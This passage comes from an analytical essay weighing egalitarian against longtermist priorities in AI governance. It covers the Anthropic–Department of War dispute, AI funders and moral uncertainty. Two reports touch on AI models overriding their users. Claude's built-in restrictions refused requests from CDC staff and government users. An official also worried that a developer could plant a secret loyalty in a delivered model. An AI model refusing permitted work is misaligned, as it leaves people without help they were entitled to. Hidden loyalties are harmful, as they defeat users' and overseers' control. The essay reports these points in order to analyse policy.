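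Egalitarians who ignore the loss of future generations still face this choice. In expectation, the project would prevent 80 million deaths among the eight billion people now alive and subject 240 million people to dictatorship. A prioritarian who thinks life under the dictatorship would be poor but much better than death could accept the project. A relational egalitarian has firmer grounds to reject it, as does anyone who thinks the 1-point reduction is too speculative to rely on.

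Regulating several companies is much less divisive than creating a single AI project. Longtermists who worry most about extinction would support inspections and waiting periods to gain time for safety research, although many would want much longer waits. Longtermists who fear dictatorship would value evaluators who could notice a plot to seize power. Egalitarians who don't believe in extinction risk can still support strict regulation because it makes powerful companies answer to the public.

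Preventing a catastrophe is one of a longtermist's highest priorities, so longtermists would support testing frontier models more strongly than prioritarians would. A prioritarian might care more about taxing AI profits or helping very poor people directly, since the tests would do little for someone living on $3 a day unless they prevented a disaster.

Egalitarians and longtermists would also write somewhat different laws. A longtermist who puts preventing extinction first might accept a single national standard in exchange for strong government power to stop AI training. An egalitarian would be more reluctant to give up state laws and lawsuits, which people can use against harms that a national safety agency ignores.

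### Designs that would reduce the conflict

An international project would be safer on both views if the power to go ahead were separate from the power to stop. The draft treaty partly does this by requiring broad agreement to release a model while letting individual founders shut down data centres. A domestic law could let an agency order a short halt immediately but require a court to approve a longer one. This would give extinction-first longtermists a quick way to stop dangerous work, while an official who wanted to use a halt to punish a company would have to persuade a judge to extend it.

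Outside inspectors would be more independent if a public body chose them and a general levy on frontier developers paid for them. They should also be able to report to the legislature, since a president might want to keep some findings secret. An egalitarian would want them to examine unfair treatment of workers and customers as well as catastrophic risks.

Expiry dates could stop emergency powers from becoming permanent. The draft treaty would require a definitive agreement within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. But by then the United States could be so powerful that it had no reason to negotiate. An expiry date would give other countries more protection if they kept their own chips and switches, and if the project's exclusive right to train large models lapsed unless a new agreement was reached.

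Poorer states could have a real role in the project without being able to outvote the United States. They could send inspectors, buy access at a guaranteed price and appeal to an independent court if the members declared that they had broken the rules. A bloc of poorer states could also hold one of the keys needed to use the model's weights. Egalitarians would have the stronger reason to insist on these rights, but longtermists should want them too, because countries with a stake in the project would have less reason to steal its models or start a rival project.

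## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War

Amodei's plan would let the US government restrain AI companies, but earlier in 2026 Anthropic had tried to restrain the government by refusing to let the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department responded by excluding Anthropic from its supply chain, and two federal courts have disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful.

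### The terms in dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms of use let the department analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude, but always prohibited the two disputed uses. The department nevertheless gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

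That autumn, the department asked for new terms that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

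The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide what Claude may do and whether existing law already prohibited the surveillance that worried Amodei.

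### What AI changes about surveillance

American agencies can buy some personal data, such as phone location records, from commercial brokers without a warrant. Until recently they could not study most of it because a person had to read it. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour a month to review one person's records. Reviewing 340 million Americans would take over a million full-time analysts. If an AI system could do each review for five cents, reviewing everyone would cost $17 million a month.

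Human analysts can also refuse or tell a journalist, as Edward Snowden did in 2013, while an AI system might do neither. It would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in 1,000, it would put 340,000 innocent Americans under suspicion, and those who could not afford a lawyer would find it hardest to clear their names.

Relational egalitarians would object to surveillance even if the government never used its files, because people would have reason to fear whoever controlled the files. Longtermists worry that surveillance could make a dictatorship last by letting it find opponents before they organise. Autonomous weapons add to both concerns because they would make a coup easier.

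Some longtermists would still want more surveillance because of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, but the hypothesis is a much better argument for surveillance with strong outside oversight than for letting one department decide for itself.

### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

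At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic was the first US company to publicly receive this designation, according to CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row*.

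The formal letter that followed was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Even so, more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

### The government's case

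The government's main argument was that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said Anthropic had proposed in a December meeting that the department call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its restrictions. An army can't easily make such calls during a battle.

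Michael also argued that the department could not trust Claude. In a four-page memorandum, he warned that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during a war, and that a "black box" could contain hidden biases. He added that the company had used the press against the department during negotiations, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an active military operation.

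Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) made a milder version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Amodei had also told the department that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation. But a developer could still give a model a secret loyalty before delivering it. That is a reasonable concern about any AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

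### Two conflicting rulings

The department had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the law at issue in her court, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a military system.

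Lin relied partly on what officials did at the time. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security a few days before he called Anthropic a danger. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. But the department remained free to stop buying Claude, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasised.

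The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference with the military during a war. In its final ruling on 25 September, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one.

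*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's view that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also said that the department had given Anthropic prompt notice, and had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. It left the balancing of risks to the president and the secretary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

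The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, while the appeals court's ruling keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

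The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

### Who took sides

Fifteen outside briefs in the Washington case supported Anthropic, and one, from Thayer, supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included:

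- the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which filed together
- free-speech and digital rights groups, with the libertarian Cato Institute
- employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity
- retired military officers, 149 former judges and former defence secretary Leon Panetta
- Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and a group of businesses and investors that the American Federation of Teachers joined

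OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that agreement were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo.

In the California case, 38 people who worked at major AI companies argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing AI's potential for "catastrophic misuse". Trade associations worried that the government could treat their members the same way without any findings or fair process.

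People concerned about civil liberties and people concerned about catastrophe therefore supported the same side, mostly in separate briefs. Some groups with egalitarian aims joined them, including the teachers' union and Investor Advocates for Social Justice, but Forethought, 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute do not appear among the signatories. People can accept the arguments about free debate and fair process without taking a view on inequality or future generations, so the alliance resembles the incompletely theorised agreements that Stix and Maas recommend. Signing a brief takes little effort compared with running a research programme, so it is weak evidence of anybody's priorities.

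### When a company is the check on the state

Any limit on the government gives some power to whoever interprets and enforces it. If Anthropic could decide which surveillance counted as "mass", Americans' privacy would depend partly on a company they cannot vote out. But if the government could force Anthropic to drop its terms, the president would gain a tool that no supplier could withhold.

These powers are not equally dangerous. A company that can only refuse to sell cannot order arrests or send an army. But its refusal protects people only if the government can't buy something similar elsewhere. Suppose each supplier has an independent 50 percent chance of refusing to help with an abusive programme. The chance that the government gets no help is then 50 percent with one supplier, but about 3 percent with five.

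A company's refusal is therefore most effective when the company has few competitors, but that is also when people should worry most about its power. A monopolist could use the same leverage to demand lower taxes or weaker regulation. Competition limits that leverage, but also helps a government find a less scrupulous supplier.

Egalitarians and longtermists both have reason to defend Anthropic's right to refuse a contract without being punished, since independent companies are one obstacle to a president who wants complete control. But that right does little to protect the public once the government has switched to another supplier.

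### Statute, contract or company policy

A limit on military AI could come from a law, a contract, or a company's own policy, such as training its models to refuse certain requests.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Courts, Congress and inspectors |
| Contract | The company and the government together | Either party, by suing or ending the contract |
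| Company policy | The company alone | The company, by refusing to sell or by training its models to refuse |

A statute has the best claim to legitimacy, and it would bind every supplier and cover any models the government built itself. But the executive may interpret it in its own favour and in secret. For years the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a secret reading of the Patriot Act. After Snowden revealed this, an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the act did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended it that year.

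Existing rules on autonomous weapons are easier to change. The department's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but a secretary can rewrite the directive without Congress's approval. A contract that allows all lawful uses would then allow any use the new directive permitted.

Contracts can be much more specific than laws, and companies can negotiate them faster. But Lin's order describes Anthropic's restrictions on the department as "purely contractual": the company cannot enforce them technologically and does not directly see how the department uses Claude. It might learn of a violation only from a leak. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract, so they probably could not enforce it, and the company could agree to drop the terms at any time.

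Training a model to refuse avoids the need to watch its users, but it works less predictably. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal during a military operation could get people killed.

The best arrangement would probably combine all three. Congress could prohibit the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, define such surveillance to cover data the government buys, and require a human to authorise lethal force. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" would then exclude the worst abuses. Contracts could require records that an independent inspector could read, and companies could publish their training rules for military models, with redactions, as Forethought suggests.

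### How far the two views agree

Both views favour such limits, though longtermists who would accept almost any surveillance to prevent extinction may not. A contract with one company prevents little if its competitors will sell without restrictions, so longtermists should value it far less than a statute that prevents surveillance from entrenching a dictator. Relational egalitarians also have strong reason to prefer a statute, because they don't want people's security to depend on the goodwill of an official or an executive. A prioritarian might instead put the same effort into helping poor people directly, especially those abroad, whom Anthropic's surveillance restriction does not cover.

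The two sides would also draft the law differently. Longtermists would concentrate on the army and intelligence agencies of the leading AI countries. Egalitarians would want the law to cover police, immigration and welfare agencies also, because these have more contact with poor people than the army does. Egalitarians who apply equality across borders would object to a ban that protected only Americans, while longtermists might accept that limit to get the ban passed.

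## What funders on each side pay for

Signing a legal brief takes an organisation little effort, so its budget is better evidence of its priorities. In 2025, two funders with different outlooks made similar-sized grants for similar work. The Future of Life Institute, which works mainly on extreme risks from technology, recommended $350,000 for a Californian newsroom to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions (Future of Life Institute, *CalMatters*, 2025). The Ford Foundation, whose mission includes reducing poverty and injustice, gave the AI Now Institute $367,500 to study unaccountable power in the tech industry (Ford Foundation, *General support for research on diagnosing the harms*).

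Funders may also mean different things by "concentrated power", either the influence that technology companies have today or a future in which a small group controls everyone else.

### Three programmes

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* is the closest of the three to a longtermist's list of priorities. Longview gives mainly to reduce catastrophic risks. It fears that AI could give a small group control that lasts for generations, and thinks hard-to-reverse steps could come within five years. The call listed twelve priority areas and closed on 2 July 2026. Longview planned typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, and individuals could apply for about three months' support to move into the field. It wanted applicants to focus on extreme concentration "rather than adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities",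 and to plan for AI much more capable than that of mid-2026.

The Future of Life Institute asked for proposals in 2024, with up to $4 million to spend, and chose 13 projects. It counts control of resources, public attention and political authority as forms of power. One grant pays the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to investigate how AI developers gain influence over politics and the military. Another pays Formation Research to forecast the probability of different kinds of lock-in. The Institute for Security and Technology will work out when American agencies should let national security affect antitrust cases against AI companies.

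Humanity AI is a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, that launched in October 2025. The foundations want to reduce AI developers' influence over the technology, according to AP's *Foundations want to curb AI developers’ influence*, and have committed $500 million over five years. MacArthur's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The foundations make some grants directly, such as the $10 million described in MacArthur's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, and others through a pooled fund.

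The first pooled grants totalled $8 million, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ten organisations got $500,000 each, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, which supported Anthropic in court, and Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. The other $3 million pays for AI Civics, a project that brings communities together in libraries to discuss how they could influence AI. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) offered a further $10 million for community-led projects, only in education, labour and the arts. The two rounds total less than 4 percent of the $500 million, so they are a small sample of what the coalition may eventually fund.

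### Comparing the lists

The table combines what each programme has funded with what it has asked for.

| Work | Longview Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | Humanity AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out who controls AI | Monitoring of governments and AI companies | Investigative journalism | Support for journalists who cover AI | On all three lists |
| Surveillance | Laws and oversight | A review of existing laws | Campaigns against monitoring at work | On all three lists, with different targets |
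| Public deliberation | AI tools for citizens and legislators | New ways to discover public preferences | Community meetings and assemblies | On all three lists |
| Work and income | Research on wages, taxes and redistribution | Redistribution beyond taxation | Projects led by workers | On all three lists, with different methods |
| Secret loyalties, law-following AI and autonomous weapons | Three separate areas | Not a listed topic | Not a listed topic | On one list only |
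| Schools and the arts | Not a listed topic | Not a listed topic | Two main areas | On one list only |
| Open weights | Not a listed topic | Safeguards that resist removal | Preference for projects using open models | Possible tension |
| Data centres in democracies | Research on where to build | Not a listed topic | Not a listed topic | On one list, in tension with local campaigns |

The funders overlap most in work that involves watching powerful people, though they have different people in mind. Longview worries about a government that uses AI to monitor protesters and judges, while Humanity AI gives the example of workers who challenge surveillance by their employer. Their uses of the word "security" differ even more. Humanity AI applies it to driverless cars and automated lending decisions, whereas Longview's security work aims to stop insiders from tampering with a model.

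The tension over open weights is probably mild. Longview asks applicants whether their work could worsen other extreme risks, which would be a problem for a project that released a very capable model. But a union or school that adapts a small open model adds almost nothing to those risks.

### Data centres in democracies

Longview wants more data centres in allied democracies so that computing power is spread among several countries and democracies as a group stay ahead of authoritarian rivals. In its call, Longview invites research on the subject, since building even one large data centre would cost far more than its typical grants. 80,000 Hours had already suggested data centres in democracies outside the United States as a way to distribute power over AI.

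About 18 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the United States and China, based on the shares that Bogaart and colleagues reported. Someone who seized all American capacity would have four times as much as those other countries combined. If new construction changed the American share to 50 percent and the others' share to 40 percent, that ratio would fall to 1.25, making it much harder for one government to dominate the rest.

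The new data centres would also have to keep growing to maintain their share of the world's computing power. The computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If world capacity grew at that rate, a data centre with 1 percent of the total would have less than 0.1 percent two years later unless its owner expanded it. Nearly all the chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan, wherever the data centres are.

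Who owns a data centre matters as well as where it is. A few American companies control most of the world's AI computing capacity, and they could own many of the new data centres too. If Microsoft ran one in Germany, the German government could send police to the building, but Microsoft might be able to switch off the service from abroad. A longtermist who wants an obstacle to an American coup should therefore care whether the host country controls the chips.

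Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million in 2026, through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for work on how "middle powers" can make AI safer and keep some influence over it. The foundation gives the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore as examples, though it will consider others. The countries likely to gain are rich, and the ten named have about 500 million people, or 6 percent of the world's population. If they all built data centres, a hospital in Kenya could choose from more foreign suppliers but would still depend on them.

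Poor countries could also lose their existing ways of catching up. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals worth $10–30 million, describes how automation could end the outsourcing of call centres and software to poorer countries and encourage factories to move back to rich ones. Governments that tax wages would then have less to spend on health and welfare. An egalitarian who compares people across borders might reasonably fund these countries' tax systems before addressing the supply of chips in a rich country such as Germany.

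Some funders try to spread AI's benefits to poorer countries. Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) reports more than $75 million in grants in one year, including grants for farming advice and for a United Nations office to plan centres that would help narrow the AI divide. These grants could help their recipients a lot without affecting who controls the most powerful models.

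People who live near a data centre may not want it, because it can use a lot of water and electricity. European AI & Society Fund's *New €2m Building Narrative Power funding and learning programme* offers grants of up to €150,000 to organisations that want to change how Europeans think and talk about data centres, jobs and young people's lives. The fund has also briefed other donors on the problems data centres raise and how public interest groups are responding, according to its *AI & Market Power*. Groups the fund supports could therefore oppose the build-out that Longview prefers.

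Both sides could accept a project more easily if the host government owned some of the chips, local residents had a say over water and electricity, and poorer countries could buy a reserved share of the capacity at cost. Reserving a tenth of the capacity would hardly change the balance of power between large countries. Extinction-first longtermists might still object if the extra computing power sped up AI development.

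### Workers and communities

Longview includes wages and redistribution in its funding call because mass unemployment could make despotism more likely. It shares Hadshar's worry about governments that depend on revenue from AI, and adds that a sudden economic shock could lead a country to nationalise AI development. Longview would pay economists to model these dangers, collect data or design new taxes. By this reasoning, better incomes are valuable because they help a society resist despotism, whereas a prioritarian would want them even if they had no effect on politics.

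Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for projects centred on people whom AI already affects. Applicants should let those people define the goals and lead the work. Examples in the call include workers organising for enforceable standards on AI in the workplace and teachers holding an assembly to write guidelines for schools. Research-only projects are ineligible.

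An economist's model of future tax revenue would therefore suit Longview but not Humanity AI's call. A warehouse union's project to limit camera monitoring would suit the call, but Longview would probably find it too remote from extreme concentration of power.

If AI soon does most of the work, strikes will achieve little. That may make a longtermist doubt that worker power is worth building, but it is also a reason for workers to bargain now for rules that will last after their leverage has gone. A civil service union, for example, could ask for human approval of certain AI decisions and protection for employees who report illegal orders. Both would preserve some of the human resistance that makes coups difficult.

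Egalitarians would want such rules first in the agencies that decide welfare claims, while longtermists would want them first in the army and the intelligence services. Unions are weakest in those services, where longtermists most need them. American soldiers cannot unionise, and in March 2025 President Trump issued an order to end collective bargaining at many federal agencies, citing national security. Legislation would be more secure than a labour agreement, though a union could help get it passed.

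Community influence appeals more to relational egalitarians than to longtermists. A company that sells an AI tutor has less power over parents who can help decide whether their school uses it. That matters to egalitarians even if the parents make the same choice the company would have made. Longtermists gain less, because a school assembly has no say over how a company trains its next frontier model. Practice in collective decisions might make citizens better at resisting a power grab, but there is little evidence about the size of this effect.

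### Why AlgorithmWatch chooses differently

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, takes long-term risks seriously but works on other problems. It develops methods for assessing whether an AI system threatens fundamental rights. It has also tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, and investigated data centres, discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI.

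Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) defend these priorities in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* with several objections to longtermism. They think that its supporters treat AGI as inevitable, when citizens should be deciding which AI systems they want. They point out that estimates of AGI's risks are experts' personal judgements, not observed frequencies. They also argue that expected-value calculations favour whatever is easy to count, which puts human rights at a disadvantage from the start because the calculations can include trillions of future lives but not dignity or justice.

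Some of this criticism applies better to calculations about extinction than to concern about concentrated power. Longview admits that it has no detailed forecast of how extreme concentration could happen. People can also plan for more capable AI without thinking it inevitable, and the rapid improvement of models since September 2025 makes such planning easier to defend. The point about human rights is stronger. Someone who opposes domination because it wrongs people can't express the whole objection as a number of lives or years of well-being.

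Loi and colleagues add that longtermist ethics suits AI companies, because research on a distant catastrophe does not threaten their current profits. Longview's call fits this claim poorly, because companies would find several of its aims inconvenient. Those aims include limits on what companies supply to governments, audits of how they train models, and public rules for the models they use internally.

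They also describe a route to disaster that they think longtermists neglect. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and governments could then lose the ability to cooperate, so the world might fail to deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as AI that pursues the wrong goals, but acknowledge that showing longtermists are biased against such explanations would take empirical research. If they are right about the route, longtermists have a reason to fund human rights work, although each uncertain step weakens that reason.

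The paper argues that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as longtermists let a small chance of extinction outweigh everything else. This fairly describes longtermists who handle moral uncertainty by multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous populations. But many people who care about the long run reject that method, and the paper itself accepts that future individuals matter. It also raises concerns about influential organisations in AI policy, including the Future of Life Institute, yet the institute's grants on lobbying and surveillance are close to AlgorithmWatch's own interests.

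The paper supports its claim that longtermism receives "outsized resources" by citing $336 million that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had directed to AI safety research. But a month after the paper appeared, Humanity AI's founders committed $500 million. Although the two figures cover different periods and much of the $500 million will go to schools and the arts, funders who care about present harms are not short of money in general.

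### How many people work on this

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working to prevent extreme AI-enabled concentration of power, and fewer who did so full time. The only public grant round it knew of was a $4 million programme, though private funding was also available. By comparison, about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*.

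More money has since become available. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* invited newcomers to apply by 1 February 2026 for funding, expert advice and help starting projects. Longview's call followed, and two grants at the top of its typical range would total $4 million in a year. Astralis added about $10 million for middle powers, only part of which concerns concentration of power. If one person's work cost $200,000 a year, $10 million would pay for a year of work by 50 people, roughly the size of the whole field in 2025.

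These offers don't show how many people have started work. Longview still described the area as nascent in 2026 and offered to pay for training. Stead and Hobbs found that relatively few organisations were working on it. A sudden increase in funding may do less than the totals suggest if the same few experts apply for all of it.

The count also depends on whose work qualifies. 80,000 Hours excludes the many people in governments, courts, universities and campaign groups who work against milder concentrations of power. An egalitarian who thinks antitrust lawyers and trade unionists are working on the same problem would count many thousands of people in the field. A longtermist could reply that few of them are preparing for an army without human soldiers or a government that doesn't need taxpayers.

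### Moral disagreement or division of labour

Funders who support different work can still agree about what matters, because donors look for opportunities that others have missed, and extra money usually achieves less in a crowded field. Suppose the good that a field does is proportional to the square root of its funding. One field has $90 million, another has nothing, and a donor has $10 million to give. The donor's money would do 3.16 units of good in the empty field and 0.51 in the crowded one. Even a donor who thought a unit of good in the crowded field was worth six times as much should choose the empty one.

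Coefficient Giving divides its work between funds. Its call about health and poverty leaves out catastrophes and extinction because another fund covers them. Someone who saw only one of these programmes might think the organisation was purely longtermist, or that it had no interest in the long run.

Funders also choose work they are good at judging. A foundation that has supported unions for decades can tell a promising labour campaign from a weak one, while Longview may be better at assessing a proposal to detect secret loyalties. Funders also face legal restrictions. Longview's charitable status limits what it can fund, and it cannot make grants to individuals in India or China. Humanity AI requires the lead organisation in its open call to be an American charity.

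The funders also do not divide neatly between the two moral views. Humanity AI's call supports work only in the United States, so it does not directly help people living on $3 a day. A prioritarian might prefer Coefficient Giving's call, even though that funder grew out of the effective altruism movement that AlgorithmWatch criticises. Humanity AI's ten foundations may also hold different theories of justice.

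Calls for proposals are weaker evidence than completed grants, since a funder may receive no good applications in an area it likes. Grants are imperfect evidence too, because they don't show what the funder would have chosen if nobody else were giving. Funding for opposition is more informative. While a donor may approve of data centres and still leave them to other funders, one who pays for a campaign to stop them probably disapproves of them.

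## Comparing the cases and choosing under moral uncertainty

A donor who can't decide between the two moral views needs to know how much a proposal offers each of them, and what to do when it offers one much more than the other. These are the answers to the three questions for the main proposals:

| Proposal | Do both views favour it? | How strongly, compared with other uses of the same effort? | Do both want the same version? |
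|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI-enabled coups | Yes, unless the safeguards make unjust laws harder to change | Longtermists and relational egalitarians strongly, prioritarians less | Mostly, though longtermists would concentrate on the leading AI countries |
| Sharing AI profits | Yes | Prioritarians strongly, longtermists weakly | No: prioritarians want payments to the world's poorest, longtermists want limits on the largest fortunes |
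| Legal limits on military AI and surveillance | Mostly | Longtermists and relational egalitarians strongly, prioritarians less | Partly: egalitarians would include police and welfare agencies |
| Testing and waiting periods for AI developers | Mostly | Longtermists strongly, prioritarians less | Partly: egalitarians would keep state laws and lawsuits |
| Releasing model weights | Yes for models that help attackers little, but longtermists disagree about the most capable ones | Egalitarians moderately, longtermists strongly for or against | No: egalitarians want cheap models, longtermists who fear dictatorship want the newest |
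| More data centres in democracies | Uncertain | Longtermists moderately, egalitarians weakly | No: egalitarians want access for poor countries and a say for residents |
| A single Western AI project | No | Relational egalitarians strongly against, longtermists divided | No |

Coup prevention comes closest to a yes on all three questions. Most of the other proposals help both sides but matter much more to one, and philosophers disagree about what someone who is morally uncertain should do in that situation.

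### Four options with invented scores

Suppose a donor is torn between a prioritarian kind of egalitarianism and longtermism. The donor has one budget and four ways to spend it, and scores each option from 0 to 10 under each view. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Use of the whole budget | Egalitarian score | Longtermist score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to very poor people | 10 | 0 |
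| Sharing AI profits | 7 | 2 |
| Coup prevention | 4 | 8 |
| Reducing extinction risk | 1 | 10 |

Let *p* be the probability the donor gives to the egalitarian view being correct (their credence in it). Their credence in longtermism is then 1 − *p*.

### Following the likeliest view

The simplest rule is to act on whichever view seems most probable. Gustafsson notes that philosophers call it by the disparaging name My Favourite Theory. The donor would fund cash transfers if *p* were above 0.5 and work to prevent extinction if it were below. The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require comparing how much is at stake on each view.

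However, the result depends on how finely the donor divides the views. A donor might have 40 percent credence in longtermism and 60 percent in egalitarianism, with 20 percent each for prioritarianism, relational egalitarianism and the belief that inequality is bad in itself. Longtermism would then be the favourite, even though the donor thought it was probably wrong.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives a more extreme example. Tracy is almost certain that prioritarianism is true, but doesn't know exactly how much extra weight the worse off should get. She has 1 percent credence in each of 98 versions and 2 percent in utilitarianism, which gives everyone's well-being the same weight. All 98 versions favour an equal distribution of some benefit over a slightly larger but unequal one. The rule still tells Tracy to choose the unequal distribution, because she has more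 credence in utilitarianism than in any one version of prioritarianism.

Tracy could instead choose the option that is most likely to be right. This solves the counting problem, but it still ignores the stakes and rules out some sensible compromises. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan is evenly divided over whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. One of her options is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a second is slightly wrong on both. They think she should choose the second.

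Coup prevention is a similar compromise for the donor. Neither view ranks it first, so someone who followed the view they thought most likely to be true, or chose the option most likely to be best, would never fund it.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues recommend a rule that takes the stakes into account. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral view is the strength of the reasons that view gives for choosing it. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across views, weighted by the person's credence in each. If *E* is an option's egalitarian score and *L* its longtermist score, the donor should choose the option with the highest value of

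*pE* + (1 − *p*)*L*

With equal credence in the two views, coup prevention scores highest, at 6, ahead of extinction work (5.5), cash transfers (5) and profit sharing (4.5). But it ranks first only if *p* is between 0.40 and about 0.57. The donor should fund extinction work below that range and cash transfers above it, and profit sharing does not rank first at any value of *p*.

Small changes to the scores move this range a lot. If longtermists gave coup prevention 7 instead of 8, the range would shrink to 0.50–0.54. If egalitarians gave it 8 instead of 4, as a relational egalitarian might, the range would widen to 0.22–0.80. Someone who already favours coup prevention could easily choose scores that make it win, so Lewis's suspicion of convenient agreement applies to these numbers too.

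The main argument for the rule is that people already weigh outcomes by their probability when they are uncertain about facts. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is sure she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person but doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She could be unsure what chickens experience, or which experiences make an animal a person in the moral sense. She may not even know which kind of doubt she has, and it would be strange if she had to find out before deciding what to eat.

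Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, question the analogy because moral views may have no common unit, whereas a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars. They also think that someone torn between two charities should often give to both, which the rule seldom recommends. Suppose Jane has 60 percent credence that a dollar does five times as much good spent on deworming pills as on soup kitchens, and 40 percent credence in the reverse. She would have to spend her whole fortune on deworming to maximise expected choiceworthiness.

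### Splitting the budget

Some large funders divide their money. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes dividing money among four "worldviews", each a set of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. One prioritizes measurable gains in well-being, often for very poor people, and another prioritizes preventing global catastrophes. The third focuses on scientific progress and the fourth on animals.

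Coefficient Giving defends this mainly by arguing that there may be no common scale for comparing worldviews. It adds that good opportunities within any one worldview eventually run out, and that working on several makes it easier to change course. It accepts that, as a result, it will not do the most good by any single standard.

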